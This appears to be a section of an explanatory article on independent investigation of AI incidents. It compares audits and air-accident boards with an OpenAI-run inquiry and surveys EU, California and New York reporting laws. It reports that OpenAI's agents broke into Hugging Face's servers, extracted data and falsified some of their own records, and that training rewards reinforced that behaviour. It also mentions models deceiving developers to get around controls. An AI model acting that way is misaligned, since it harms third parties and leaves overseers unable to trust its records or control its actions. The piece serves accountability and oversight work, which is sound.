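Other fields have had to decide who should examine an organisation that holds most of the evidence about itself. Company accounts are the most familiar case. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from selling other services to the energy company Enron than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed in late 2001, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The Act barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and set up a public body to inspect auditors. It also made destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation a serious crime.

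The company still pays its auditor, so the conflict of interest remains. METR avoids this by refusing payment, but an investigator that depends on a company for access has a similar reason to be tactful.

In the United States, air accidents are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, which has been independent of the aviation regulator, the Department of Transportation, since 1975. The board can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it takes charge of the flight recorders. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the analysis and decides what to publish. Under international rules, the purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which gives people less reason to hide their mistakes.

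| | Audit of a US listed company | US air-accident investigation | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the investigator | A committee of the company's directors | The law | OpenAI |
| Who controls the evidence | The company, which must open its books | The safety board | OpenAI, which supplied data on request |
| Who decides what appears | The auditor writes its own opinion | The safety board | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

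One of the LessWrong critics asked for the kind of access the safety board has, and for legislation if companies will not grant it. The comparison is fair as far as powers go, but the evidence is different. A flight recorder is built to survive a crash and stores a limited set of measurements that specialists can read. OpenAI's agents left records far too long for people to read, and had falsified some of them. An investigator with full legal powers would still have needed AI analysts, but could have chosen them itself and spent months on the work.

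### What METR proposes

METR published its own plan shortly before the investigation began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to systematically log cases where agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in a May 2026 report, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

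In a full inquiry, investigators would establish what the agents did and how their reasoning developed, look for the cause in their training, and check whether the developer's planned remedies address that cause. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

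METR accepts that a broader investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries first so that the public gets the basic facts quickly. The investigation at OpenAI was one of these narrower inquiries. OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts and interviews, but they could not run the main model or search its training data. They therefore depend on OpenAI to explain the causes, and it reports that some of the behaviour became more common during training because the models received rewards for it.

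### Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or policing, to log events automatically. Companies that provide or use these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. A provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the gravest cases. Before reporting, it may not alter the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

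The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These powers are closer to the safety board's than any METR had at OpenAI.

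The Act may not fully cover an incident like the one in July. It largely exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the damage. The Act also defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in that exposes code and credentials may not qualify.

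California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has a similar gap. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the test exception applies. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours.

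A criminal investigation could compel a company to hand over far more. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, and Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US law against computer fraud. One of his readers answered that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, because the events looked more like recklessness.

Reporting deadlines also start only when a developer knows or has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI found evidence of its own involvement on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.
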